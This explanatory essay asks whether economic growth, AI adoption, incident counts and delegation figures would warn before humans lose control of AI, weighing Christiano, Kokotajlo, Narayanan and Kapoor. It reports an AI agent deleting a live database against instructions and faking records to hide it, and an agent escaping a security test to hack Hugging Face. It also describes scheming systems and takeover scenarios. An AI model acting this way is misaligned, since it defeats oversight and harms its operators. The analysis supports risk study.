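# Would economic and deployment indicators give warning before humans lose control of AI?

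## What counts as loss of control, and what counts as a warning

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which humans can no longer constrain, correct or shut down an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, includes it among the safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report.

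Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The evidence does not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability.

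One can examine whether monitoring would give warning in time without first settling how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Statisticians, investors and researchers already collect a good deal of data on AI, including productivity, adoption, market prices, incident reports, and how much work and authority firms hand to AI systems. If some of these figures would change recognisably before humans lost control, governments and companies would have a chance to act. Otherwise, stable figures would not be reassuring.

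### Degrees and paths

People often use "loss of control" to mean quite different events. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live production database, against explicit and repeated instructions, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. The EU code refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would cover this case. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition would exclude this case, because the company regained control fairly easily.

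*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult but still possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The degrees differ in severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and in persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The paper sets the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level risks.

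The degrees are useful, but they rest on little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They used that same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their data cannot distinguish a failure that does little damage but that nobody can end from one that does great damage but is over in a day. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants a warning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its whole scheme on it: if recovery is extremely costly, a response plan can still help after the event, but if recovery is impossible, only prevention can help. The $1.4 billion line can be used to sort outcomes but not to warn of them, because the damage can only be estimated afterwards.

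Humans can also lose control at different speeds. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, contrast a decisive loss, which is an overt and quick takeover, with an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of the gradual path, argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and other large systems without any single transformative advance in AI or any hostile machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that several gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its uncertain nature did not suit their method, so the three degrees come mostly from scenarios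 that end in a definite harmful event.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In an active loss, the AI system works against human oversight. In a passive one, people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. The House of Lords Library gives the usual reasons, which are that decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, people trust automated answers too much, and competitive pressure leads them to automate more than anyone can supervise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. Passive loss can be abrupt and active loss gradual. Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss include groups of AI systems that interact faster than humans can oversee them, which would be sudden and involve no hostile intent. A system that worked against its overseers might take years to undermine their control.

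The active path usually begins with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. However, Uuk and colleagues point out that people may still control a misaligned system if they have sufficient safeguards around it. Evidence of misalignment is therefore evidence of danger, but only indirect evidence that people have lost control.

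*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and Apollo Research defines it in much the same way. Unlike the agent that walked to the wrong spot, a scheming system would hide its misalignment, so it is the hardest case for any indicator that depends on people noticing bad behaviour.

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before public release or without one. It matters because outsiders may not know that the system exists. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders learned of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, its abilities and the internal risk assessment in March 2026, weeks before any announcement, because the company had left data about the model in an unsecured store. Adoption surveys and sales figures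 would not have shown that the model existed.

### The point of no return

A warning has to come before humans lose most of their ability to prevent a lasting loss of control, which could happen before an AI system visibly takes charge. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo calls this moment the *point of no return* and argues that it is the date to care about. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a comparison with climate change, where the effects arrive long after the time for action.

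Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come years before a milestone such as world output doubling in four years. He gives three examples, and in none of them has an AI seized anything. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The conquest might take years, but the outcome is already fixed, and the economy need not have changed. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. The growth figures probably would have changed by then, but that growth would be part of what prevented a response. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take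 the risk seriously.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control is fully observable only after it happens, by which time it may be too late to prevent it.

There may be no single point of no return. People's influence over the future might shrink gradually, as Kokotajlo allows, and some of it might return. A comment on *ai timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" version, at which people could still switch the systems off but the geopolitical will to do so has gone, and objects that political will comes and goes. This objection seems right, so nobody should expect to date the point of no return precisely, perhaps even in hindsight. It can still be understood as a period in which options become fewer and harder to carry out. Someone designing a warning would then want it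 to come early in that period.

### What makes a signal a warning

During the Cold War, intelligence services looked for warnings of missile launches and troop movements before they happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt that practice to AI, with warning levels from 0 to 5. They distinguish an indicator, a development that analysts decide in advance to watch for, from an indication, the evidence that it is occurring. Choosing indicators in advance is useful because almost any event can look like a warning in hindsight. But it does not show that the chosen indicators are good ones. A good signal has to meet three conditions.

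To give warning, an indicator must change early enough. A *leading indicator* changes before the event it is meant to warn of, and a *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. The same indicator can lead one event and lag another. For example, a surge in economic growth might come well before an AI system openly took power but after the point of no return, which is the event that a warning must precede.

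A warning must also leave people time to act on it. Its *lead time*, the time between the signal becoming visible and the point of no return, must be longer than people need to recognise the signal and respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a statistic appears once a quarter, that analysts need four readings to tell a trend from noise, and that governments need another six months to agree on what to do. A genuine signal with a year's lead time would then come too late. Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than human decision cycles. For accidental losses, he therefore favours automatic circuit-breakers set up in advance, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Such measures reduce the lead time a warning must provide.

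The remaining condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that the signal must be more probable when control is eroding than when it is not. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal if control is eroding divided by its probability if control is secure. If the ratio is 1, even a dramatic signal provides no information about whether control is eroding.

A signal's value as a warning depends on how much more often it appears when control is eroding than when it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that control is eroding in 50 of 1,000 possible worlds, a prior probability of 5%. If a signal appears in 90% of these bad worlds and 80% of the good ones, it appears in 45 bad worlds and 760 good ones. An observer who sees it should then put the probability that control is eroding at 45/805, or about 5.6%, which is barely above the prior. If the signal appeared in only 10% of the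 good worlds, it would appear in 45 bad worlds and 95 good ones, and the probability would rise to 45/140, or about 32%. The ratio of the signal's frequency in bad worlds to its frequency in good ones is 1.125 in the first case and 9 in the second.

The same arithmetic applies when a signal fails to appear. The weak signal is absent in 5 bad worlds and 190 good ones, so its absence lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.6%. The absence of this signal is more informative than its presence. Weak signals can also add up, and ten independent ones with a ratio of 1.125 would together raise 5% to about 15%. But independence is a strong assumption. Productivity, adoption and share prices may all rise simply because AI has become more useful, and counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would then overstate the evidence for a loss of control.

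Nobody knows the real ratios. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not test their detection methods on real-world loss-of-control incidents because no one had confirmed any, so there is no record of how often a given signal came first. Simulation is a partial substitute. Huang and colleagues scored 13 AI models for misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores together. The result had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model pursued a harmful objective undetected in 400 contained test cases. This is some evidence that simple tests can predict dangerous behaviour in more elaborate ones, but it doesn't show how often high scores would occur when people keep control.

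The conditions also conflict. If AI systems across many data centres refused to shut down, the likelihood ratio would be enormous, but there would be almost no lead time. A rise in the number of firms using AI might come years before a loss of control, but we would expect it in almost any future where AI works, including those where humans keep control.

### Four kinds of indicator, four views

The candidate indicators fall into four groups. Economic indicators include the growth rate of labour productivity. Deployment and usage indicators include the share of firms that use AI in their operations. Incident indicators count cases where AI systems have misbehaved. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly, and Bollinger and colleagues report that this search found 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025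 and March 2026. Indicators of *delegation* measure how much firms give AI systems work to do, work to check, or the authority to decide. They include the human review rate, which is the share of AI agents' activity that a person looks at.

Which of these deserve attention depends on how one expects control to be lost, and four views compete.

- Economic growth would speed up first, because AI systems able to escape human control would also be able to do a large share of the world's paid work, and firms would put them to it.
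- Control could be lost before the economy changes, because a small number of very capable systems inside a few companies might be enough, while the rest of the world had barely begun to adopt them.
- A useful system and a misaligned one look the same until it is too late, because a system with hidden goals would have every reason to do good work in the meantime.
- Control erodes through delegation, as people hand over tasks, then the checking of those tasks, then the decisions, and each of these steps can be measured directly while it is happening.

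## The view that growth and adoption would speed up first

The best-known statement of this view is *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. Christiano expects it to last years rather than days or weeks, and calls this a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff in his sense brings large changes sooner, so the name is a little misleading. He and his opponents both expect overwhelmingly powerful systems at some point, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before that. Christiano thinks that systems that are very powerful, but not overwhelmingly so, will already have changed it radically.

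### Slightly worse systems come first

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse system would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as large a military advantage. So he expects the economy to have changed a great deal by the time the incredibly capable system arrives.

Christiano argues that the profit motive makes a sudden jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming AI unlikely. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train a system that merely transformed the world, and enjoyed six months of enormous profits. A sudden jump would require investors to have missed that opportunity, but he expects people to see very capable AI coming and to invest heavily.

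Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours, but their technology is far less advanced. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, he argues, do try to make their systems useful and will add any helpful feature as early as they can. He similarly expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

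The reply weakens the counterexample, but it doesn't establish that AI will progress smoothly. Christiano's argument still depends on small differences in design producing small differences in effect, which is true of many products but not of everything engineers build. It also depends on the profits coming from the wider economy. A company that used its best system mainly for AI research might benefit greatly before economic growth figures changed.

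### The doubling test

Christiano proposed a test to distinguish his view from the alternative. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the present rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the prediction would be trivial, because a year in which output doubles normally lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Suppose growth stays at 3% and then jumps to 100%. Output rises by only 13% in the four years before the jump, so Christiano is wrong. Now suppose growth runs at 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.2 in the first four years, so he is right. The year of 12% growth, four times today's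 rate, would end two years before the doubling year began.

Slow growth is reassuring to someone who accepts the prediction. If the economy grew by 3% over the past year, the prediction allows a one-year doubling to begin three years from now only if growth averages about 25% a year until then. Rapid growth is harder to interpret, because it could be about equally likely whether or not humans are close to losing control of AI. The prediction is also about output rather than the point of no return, as Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*.

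By 2023 Christiano himself had come to think that AI would have a large effect on total output only fairly close to explosive growth, whether his view or the rival one was right. He therefore looked at the revenue of AI systems instead. He expects this to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. Believers in a fast takeoff expect less, but it is unclear how much less, so Christiano spread their forecast evenly over the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. If revenue passes $1 billion before growth explodes, that rules out a third of the range and favours his view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out and the ratio is 3 to 1.

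A critic replied that belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much present-day systems will earn. They might become as important as the internet and then level off, before a different kind of AI took over. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine could still arrive suddenly then. This reply seems fair, and it limits what we can infer from rising revenue. Even a ratio of 3 to 1 would be evidence about how gradual progress is, not about whether control is eroding.

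### How long the gap might be

In a 2023 model for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks that by the end of this period AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it were inclined to.

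Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable system takes 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Human effort and investment alone would produce that increase in about eight years. But AI would do more and more of the research along the way, which brings his median estimate down to three years. He is very uncertain, and gives a 10% chance that the gap is less than about four months and a 10% chance that it is more than 20 years.

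The three-year lead time would be less useful if the $10 trillion did not appear in the statistics at the start, and it might not. The model leaves out the lag between developing AI and deploying it, and it classes a task as readily automatable if firms could profitably reorganise around the AI within a year, whether or not they do. Davidson considered defining takeoff by a rise in economic growth from 5% to 30% a year, but noted that bottlenecks could delay the effect on output while AI's abilities grew explosively. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If it is much easier, AI could be doing most AI research before it could do a fifth of the work in the rest of the economy.

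### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also reassuring, but for nearly the opposite reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, and that people will keep control because they adopt it slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable, and their examples include electricity.

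They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers could not safely put cars that drove poorly on the road to gather data. Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

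Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will require a system to perform reliably in less critical settings before letting it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. Control failures would therefore appear while the stakes were small, and firms would have a commercial reason to fix them. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the self-driving industry, where the cautious Waymo prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

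This argument is strong for systems that fail openly, but weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. Those are some tools for solving the problem, but the commercial filter wouldn't catch a system that passed every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis and locate the risks mainly in deployment rather than development.

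Slow adoption would also make Christiano's indicator less reliable. If firms need decades to reorganise around AI, growth could stay near 3% while laboratories built extremely capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they think a system has little power until people deploy it. But steady growth would then be weak evidence about what the laboratories have built, and a better indicator would be how quickly firms adopt AI for consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment.

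### The events of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its confinement during a security test, reached the internet and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

Narayanan had restated his position shortly before the news broke. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that recursively improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it, and he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), which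 introduced his view as the claim that past revolutionary technologies provide a road map for dealing with AI.

The qualification about recursive self-improvement limits the framework considerably. Many of those who fear a sudden loss of control expect it to happen through recursive self-improvement, so the framework covers only cases in which their main worry has not come true. It offers no way to tell in advance that the discontinuity is coming, and adoption figures would be a poor guide because the early stages would take place inside AI companies.

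The Hugging Face incident fits the framework in one respect. The failure occurred in a test, people noticed it, and OpenAI had a chance to learn from it before giving a similar agent more important work. But the test was supposed to be the low-stakes setting, and the agent got out of it and reached the outside world before any customer had demanded that it be reliable.

### From gradual progress to a warning

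Neither gradual progress nor slow adoption is a warning in itself. To get from either of them to the conclusion that people would have time to prevent a loss of control, one needs something like the following premises:

1. Weaker AI systems come into wide use before any system that could escape control.
2. The weaker systems fail in ways similar to how the dangerous ones would fail.
3. People see these failures and understand what they mean.
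4. Enough time then remains to act before the point of no return.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. People might still get a warning by another route, such as laboratory tests, so this would not be the overall chance of a warning.

Christiano mostly defends the claim about wide use. His profit argument is a good reason to expect valuable weaker systems to exist, and a fairly good reason to expect companies to sell them. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the same claim using the history of technology, and add that low-stakes uses will come first. Davidson's model assumes that abilities improve continuously, and doesn't show that anyone deploys the weaker systems.

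There is much less support for the idea that weak systems fail in the same ways as dangerous ones. Christiano's continuity argument is about usefulness, and failures need not change as smoothly. Developers try to fix the failures they see, so those that remain in stronger systems may be ones nobody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that weak and dangerous systems fail alike when they take orders too literally, but for deceptive systems they mostly assume that detection will keep up.

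Whether people would understand the failures probably depends on the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where crashes are relatively easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Christiano expects it to become quite obvious that AI will transform the world, but someone could believe that and still misread a particular failure. Kokotajlo distinguishes economic growth from small failures that people can learn from and from widespread alarm about risk, and thinks the three are probably not very strongly correlated.

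Christiano, who is known for advocating the view that takeoff will be slow, thinks researchers would have some time to experiment with safety methods and policymakers some time to respond. But he expects the process to take only a few years in a rapidly changing world, and warns that people could easily fail unless they prepare beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have decades, assuming that adoption in consequential tasks stays slow. They accept that if adoption became very rapid, regulators might be unable to intervene until it was too late, so they want someone to keep measuring it.

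## The view that control could be lost before the economy changes

If Christiano is right, AI will have changed the economy a great deal before any system can escape human control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against counting on this, because economic growth may not reach about 9% a year, roughly three times the present rate, until after the point of no return.

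### Two thresholds and two delays

Kokotajlo argues that AI is the only thing likely to cause such a speed-up in growth soon. Fusion power or space mining could do it in principle, but he doubts that either will within twenty years. So growth will speed up some time after AI acquires certain abilities. A point of no return caused by AI will also follow certain abilities, but the abilities and the delay may be different. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to arrive together. He compares forecasting AI from growth trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, since both try to predict a cause from its delayed effect.

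This is a good argument that growth is an unreliable warning, but it doesn't show whether growth would speed up before or after the point of no return. The essay allows that growth might speed up at the same time, or years earlier. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo went further, saying that the point of no return would probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where it does. That claim has to be supported by particular scenarios, because being uncertain about both dates is no reason to favour one order over the other.

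### How control could go first

Control could be lost before the economy changes if AI improves itself very quickly. The abilities that matter might be closely related, so that AI goes from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Economic growth would then speed up shortly after the point of no return. Kokotajlo argues that growth is a poor guide whether or not the important abilities arrive together. If they do, growth comes too late to help. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the profitable ones. The second argument is weaker than the first, since abilities that arrive separately might still arrive in a predictable order.

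AI might also take political or military power before it changes the economy, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this could be easier. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people do, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could still direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Taking power could also be faster, since factories take years to build and Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

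Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might not need to seize power, because it could be enough to neutralise the people who would otherwise stop it. In 2020 those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers. If the method used to make a system safe had failed, the system would only need to persuade officials that it had worked, and respected people would probably be telling them so already. European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other, so rivalry between AI systems might not prevent humans from losing control. In another version, the AI has no goals of its own, but a company or government that dismisses the risk uses it to win the argument about that risk.

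Growth could also stay low because the best technology is not for sale. In a cold war between great powers, governments might hoard most advanced AI research. Kokotajlo credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea that regulation might also keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get round the rules. Competition between countries makes this somewhat less likely, since a government would find it hard to keep its industries closed to AI while a neighbour's economy was growing by 20% a year.

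In the least dramatic scenario, AI tools speed up research, which produces better tools, which speed up research further. By the time one generation has spread widely enough to raise economic growth above 3%, researchers have built several better ones, and at least one of these can bring about the point of no return quickly. For this to happen, companies only have to improve AI faster than everyone else adopts it; nobody has to hide anything or stage a coup.

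Kokotajlo points out that the more such scenarios there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them happens before growth speeds up. But he gives no probabilities for them, and a critic could write an equally long list of ways for AI to make money first, so the length of the list is weak evidence. The research scenario provides most of the support for this view, because it follows from the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect.

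### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks people outside Europe had already passed a kind of point of no return by 1700, because European dominance would have been much harder to prevent then than in 1000 or 1500. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

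Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. For instance, it is unclear what in this history corresponds to a failure of AI alignment, and other episodes might be closer parallels. Christiano also objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously.

World totals can hide growth in the places where it starts. According to the Maddison Project, a historical database, Britain's population grew from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700. That is about 0.4% a year, roughly three times the rate over the previous five centuries. Population is a fair guide to output in an agrarian economy, so someone watching the leading countries would have seen a change well before 1850. Kokotajlo replies that by 1700, when the change was becoming clear, it was already too late, though he came to think the precedent supported him less than he had supposed. He accepts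 that figures for the most advanced country are better than world figures. Anyone using growth as a warning should therefore watch the countries that lead in AI.

### When growth would give warning

Kokotajlo's two delays can be turned into a small model. Growth gives a useful warning only if

*date AI can speed up growth + diffusion delay + publication delay + response time*

comes before

*date AI can take over + delay until the point of no return*.

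The diffusion delay is how long AI takes to spread far enough to raise growth. The publication delay is how long statisticians then take to show the increase convincingly. The table gives two invented cases, with times measured in months from the date when AI could first speed up growth.

| Event | Growth warns | Growth does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| AI has spread enough to raise growth | 18 | 18 |
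| Statistics show the rise | 24 | 24 |
| Governments have responded | 36 | 36 |
| AI can take over | 48 | 12 |
| Point of no return | 54 | 18 |

In the case where growth rises early enough to serve as a warning, governments finish responding 18 months before the point of no return. In the other case, the point of no return arrives just as growth begins to rise, six months before the statistics show the rise. The economic figures are the same in both cases, so nobody could use them to tell which case they were in.

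With these delays, growth gives enough warning only if AI can speed up growth more than 30 months before it can take over. Davidson estimated a three-year gap for Open Philanthropy, which would leave six months to spare if AI could not take over until the end of it. If the gap were about four months, the short end of his range, governments would act far too late.

The diffusion delay may be longer than 18 months. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can at first reduce output, because firms must restructure to use them. Economists who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* said growth could also be delayed because firms move money from labour into data centres and computing, which does not raise GDP until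 productivity improves. Growth might therefore stay the same, or even fall, early in an AI boom.

### Could the economy respond sooner?

The most direct objection to Kokotajlo's view is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can take over the world, so weaker systems should make money first. Kokotajlo answers that growth would rise noticeably only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%. By then, he thinks, it might well have automated enough to make at least one route to the point of no return possible. The 30% figure is a guess, but his answer is reasonable, because a company can make large profits from AI that does 2% of the world's work with little noticeable effect on total output.

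*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American growth reaches 15% a year, which would be obvious. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The model describes work that AI does in the economy, so it offers little evidence about a system that its developer keeps in-house.

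Christiano was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's essay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did, so firms will be able to deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. In the model above, cutting the diffusion delay from 18 months to 6 would reduce the necessary gap from 30 months to 18. Even instant diffusion would leave a necessary gap of 12 months, because statisticians and governments would still need time. If Christiano is right, a warning is more likely, but faster product development might also come with faster AI research, which would bring forward the date when AI can take over.

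Investors and customers react to changes before they show up in national accounts. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better measure than world output, and he has since used their revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will be able to replace a leading AI company's programmers by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI developer. All three methods gave similar dates, which is some evidence that revenue tracks AI's abilities, though the forecasters prefer the speedup measure.

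Revenue and share prices are available with almost no delay, and they may reflect growth that investors only expect. But revenue would miss a system that nobody sells, and both measures would probably rise whether or not humans were keeping control. Investment is also hard to interpret. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists a rising ratio of capital to output as a possible early sign, since firms may build up certain kinds of capital before automation raises output much. Later the ratio would probably fall, as each unit of capital produced more. An analyst would therefore need to know which stage the economy had reached to tell whether a rise or a fall was the warning.

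### GDP as a measure of takeoff

The dispute is partly about what "slow takeoff" should mean. Christiano's doubling test defines it by growth in world output. Kokotajlo would rather look at conditions before the point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether AI systems are varied or nearly identical, whether many developers have them or only a few, whether people are alarmed, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they bear more directly on whether people can respond.

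Kokotajlo gives two examples in which the answers diverge from the growth figures. In one, profitable applications and a series of warning incidents have alarmed everyone, but growth is still normal when the point of no return passes, because new technology takes years to spread. Growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. Kokotajlo counts this as a slow takeoff, though it fails Christiano's test. On his view, then, people might see dangerous failures in time even if economic data showed no sign of trouble.

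In the other example, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But it is too expensive to transform the economy at once. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted, but by then humans have already lost control.

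Output is also hard to measure when prices change very unevenly. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest. The basket's cost falls by 45%, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same money still buys only about twice as much as before, so the measure barely reflects a thousandfold difference in what AI can do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises a similar worry about regulation, which might keep strong AI out of housing and medicine. It also asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists.

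Counting the tasks that AI could perform, as Davidson does, avoids these problems, but the count is much harder to observe than output. Christiano's test at least has a clear answer, though he is less certain of it than the debate might suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### The order of events in recent forecasts

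*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which growth comes slightly before the point of no return. A fictional company has fully automated its coding by March 2027. It keeps its best model to itself but releases a cheaper one in July. By August the stock market is in a historic boom, which the White House cites to reassure the public. In October a newspaper reports on a leaked memo about evidence that the newest model is misaligned. By December GDP is growing very fast, and humans probably have no chance of keeping control after that month. The AI does not openly turn on them until 2030.

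Growth figures would be almost useless as a warning in this scenario. The US government normally publishes its first estimate of quarterly output about four weeks after the quarter ends, so the figures for late 2027 would appear in January 2028. The stock market boom gives about four months' warning, but people take it as good news. The memo gives two months' warning and is far more specific. When the scenario was published, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of roughly human ability, though their median dates were later.

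The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has brought its dates forward. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with a forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

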